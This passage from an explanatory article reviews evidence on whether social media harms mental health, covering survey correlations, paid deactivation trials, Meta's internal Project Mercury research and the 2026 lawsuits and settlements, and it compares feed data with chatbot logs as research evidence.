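If people's errors in estimating their use were random, a true correlation of −0.20 between use and well-being would appear as about −0.08. But the errors may not be random. A co-author of the review writes in Flux that psychologically distressed people seem to be even worse at estimating their use. If they tend to overestimate it, a survey could find a link between use and distress where none exists. The University of Bath's summary of the review, *Warnings on the dangers of screen time are ill founded*, has a misleading title, because poor measurement can hide a harm as easily as it can create the appearance of one.

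Chat logs are a better measure of chatbot use than surveys. The cohort studies of chatbot users relied on self-reported use, whereas an export records the time of every message the user has not deleted. Researchers who collect both could test whether unhappy users overestimate the hours they spend with a chatbot.

### An argument about 0.4%

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Technology use and well-being can each be defined in many ways, and researchers who try enough combinations can find almost any result. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran thousands of versions of the analysis and reported the whole range. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and its negative association with well-being was only slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

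Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that this analysis underestimated the harm. They argued that it mixed social media with other kinds of screen use and boys with girls, and that a tiny share of variation can go with a large difference in risk. The last point is easy to check. Suppose that 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and that 10% of the heavy users are depressed compared with 5% of the others. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then:

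(0.10 − 0.05) × √(0.10 × 0.90) / √(0.055 × 0.945) ≈ 0.066

Squaring the correlation shows that heavy use explains 0.4% of the variation in depression. The association looks tiny by this measure, even though depression is twice as common among heavy users. Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows whether heavy use caused the depression or the reverse.

In 2023, a US National Academies committee reviewed the wider research and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level. The committee did not conclude that social media was harmless, and it recommended giving researchers better access to the platforms' data.

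Average effects may be small partly because people react differently. In a Dutch study from 2020, Ine Beyens and colleagues asked 63 adolescents about their social media use and mood six times a day for a week. About 46% tended to feel better after browsing, 10% felt worse, and 44% felt no different. With only around 34 answers per person, some of this spread must be chance. Still, asking each person repeatedly let the researchers look for differences that a single survey of thousands of people would miss, and the same questions could be combined with chatbot logs.

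### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some of about 1,700 American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those users' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who stayed on Facebook. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. One group was paid $150 to stay away for six weeks. The control group was paid $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five more weeks away.

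People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. Allcott and colleagues equate this to about 3.8% more people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", according to Business Today's *Switch off, feel better* (2026). People who left Instagram improved by 0.041 standard deviations, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions.

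The effects may have been larger in some groups than the averages show. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are less reliable than the main results. The trial also included nobody under 18, although much of the public debate concerns younger teenagers.

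Participants who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the trial compares Instagram with those apps, not with time offline. The same caution applies to the chatbot trial by Zhao and colleagues, because the fall in loneliness depends partly on what people did instead of using AI.

Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data and compared the results with those of the trial. The non-experimental estimates were "biased in unpredictable directions". Researchers therefore can't correct a survey's estimate of chatbot harm by assuming it is too high and reducing it by a fixed amount.

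Facebook opened at different American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin could compare students who already had access with those who did not. They found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for ChatGPT, because OpenAI opened it to people in most countries on the same day.

### What Meta's researchers found

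In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published internal research on Instagram that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Company researchers wrote on one slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the survey's 12 subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram made things better than said it made things worse.

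The correction lowers the implied share of girls affected. If 30% of girls had body image issues (an invented figure), a third of them would be 10% of all girls. But the 11 favourable results have the same weakness as the unfavourable one, because they all depend on teenagers' own opinions about what caused their feelings.

Meta's scientists also ran an experiment in 2020, called Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. It tested what happens when people stop using Facebook. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Horwitz's source was a court filing by lawyers for American school districts, who had obtained Meta's documents through discovery. The lawyers allege that Meta ended the project and later told Congress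 that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Horwitz's story covers both Facebook and Instagram, but a later version, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a reply quoted by Legal Reader, he called it a pilot in which researchers had tried and failed to overcome expectation effects. People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do. This is a reasonable objection to any trial in which people know what they have given up, including the one by Zhao and colleagues.

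This objection is weaker against the 2025 study, because its control group gave up the same app for a week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule such effects out, but they still found a small improvement. Several of them worked for Meta, but under the project's terms the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

The public had only the passages about Project Mercury that the plaintiffs' lawyers had selected. Horwitz reports that the underlying documents were not public and that Meta opposed unsealing them. Without knowing the size of the effect or the number of participants, outsiders could not tell whether Meta had hidden an important result or abandoned a poor pilot. OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT on some users before releasing them to everyone, so it may have comparable evidence about chatbots.

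### The trials and settlements of 2026

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to Kaley, a 20-year-old who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jurors awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and that Meta was to pay 70%. The jurors had to decide only whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in her depression and anxiety, not whether the apps had created them. Like Walker's "more than minimal" standard, this one allows for other causes.

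The companies pointed to medical records that indicated another possible cause, emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Like psychiatric notes that don't mention chatbots, the therapist's notes are weak evidence if nobody asked about the subject. Only nine of the 12 jurors had to support each finding, and two consistently dissented, according to Manila Bulletin's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

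Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide about 2,000 similar lawsuits. The other major cases of 2026 add little about cause:

| Case | Outcome | What it decided about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles, March | $6 million verdict, under appeal | The companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's harm |
| New Mexico against Meta, March | $375 million verdict | Nothing about any one child's mental illness |
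| State attorneys general against Meta, August | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion | Nothing |
| Second Los Angeles bellwether, autumn | Settlements before any evidence | Nothing |

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, which is also the main allegation in the states' suits against OpenAI. The second Los Angeles case ended during jury selection. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta's settlement left Snap as the only remaining defendant. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap then settled too, after Alphabet, TikTok and Meta.

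The largest settlement, Meta's $17 billion deal with states, came in August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the case to an investigation that followed the 2021 leaks. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and about $5 billion of the money depends on whether its rivals accept similar obligations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A federal judge approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

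The changes to the product could produce evidence on whether Instagram causes depression, though the size of the payment is not such evidence. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. As with Character.AI's limits, researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds, but they would need to know who actually stopped using the apps, and Meta holds those records. An independent auditor will see the raw data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

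### Why a chat log is not like a feed

A record of someone's feed shows what appeared on the screen and perhaps what they tapped, but seldom what they thought. The data on Molly's 2,100 posts would look the same whether a given post had deepened her despair or made her feel less alone. A chatbot log, by contrast, includes the user's own words, often written within a minute of the reply that prompted them, so researchers can find the message in which a belief first appears and see whether the user or the chatbot introduced it.

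This back-and-forth also makes it harder to isolate the chatbot's effect. The same Instagram post may reach thousands of people, so researchers can compare those who saw it with those who did not, or show it to volunteers. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, in response to what that person just wrote, and usually nobody else reads it. Recommendation algorithms also respond to users, but they choose among posts that already exist.

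In another respect, chatbots are easier to study than social media. A teenager who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may feel left out, even if the whole group would be happier without it. Allcott and colleagues warn that their results might have differed if many users had left at once. Someone who gives up ChatGPT does not usually lose touch with friends who still use it, so a trial that assigns people individually comes closer to measuring ChatGPT's full effect.

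The two kinds of record also play different roles in court. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. To get around it, Kaley's lawyers focused on the apps' design features, such as infinite scroll and constant notifications. A chatbot company may find it harder to rely on the law because its own product generated the replies, so the families suing OpenAI can build their cases on the words in the transcript.
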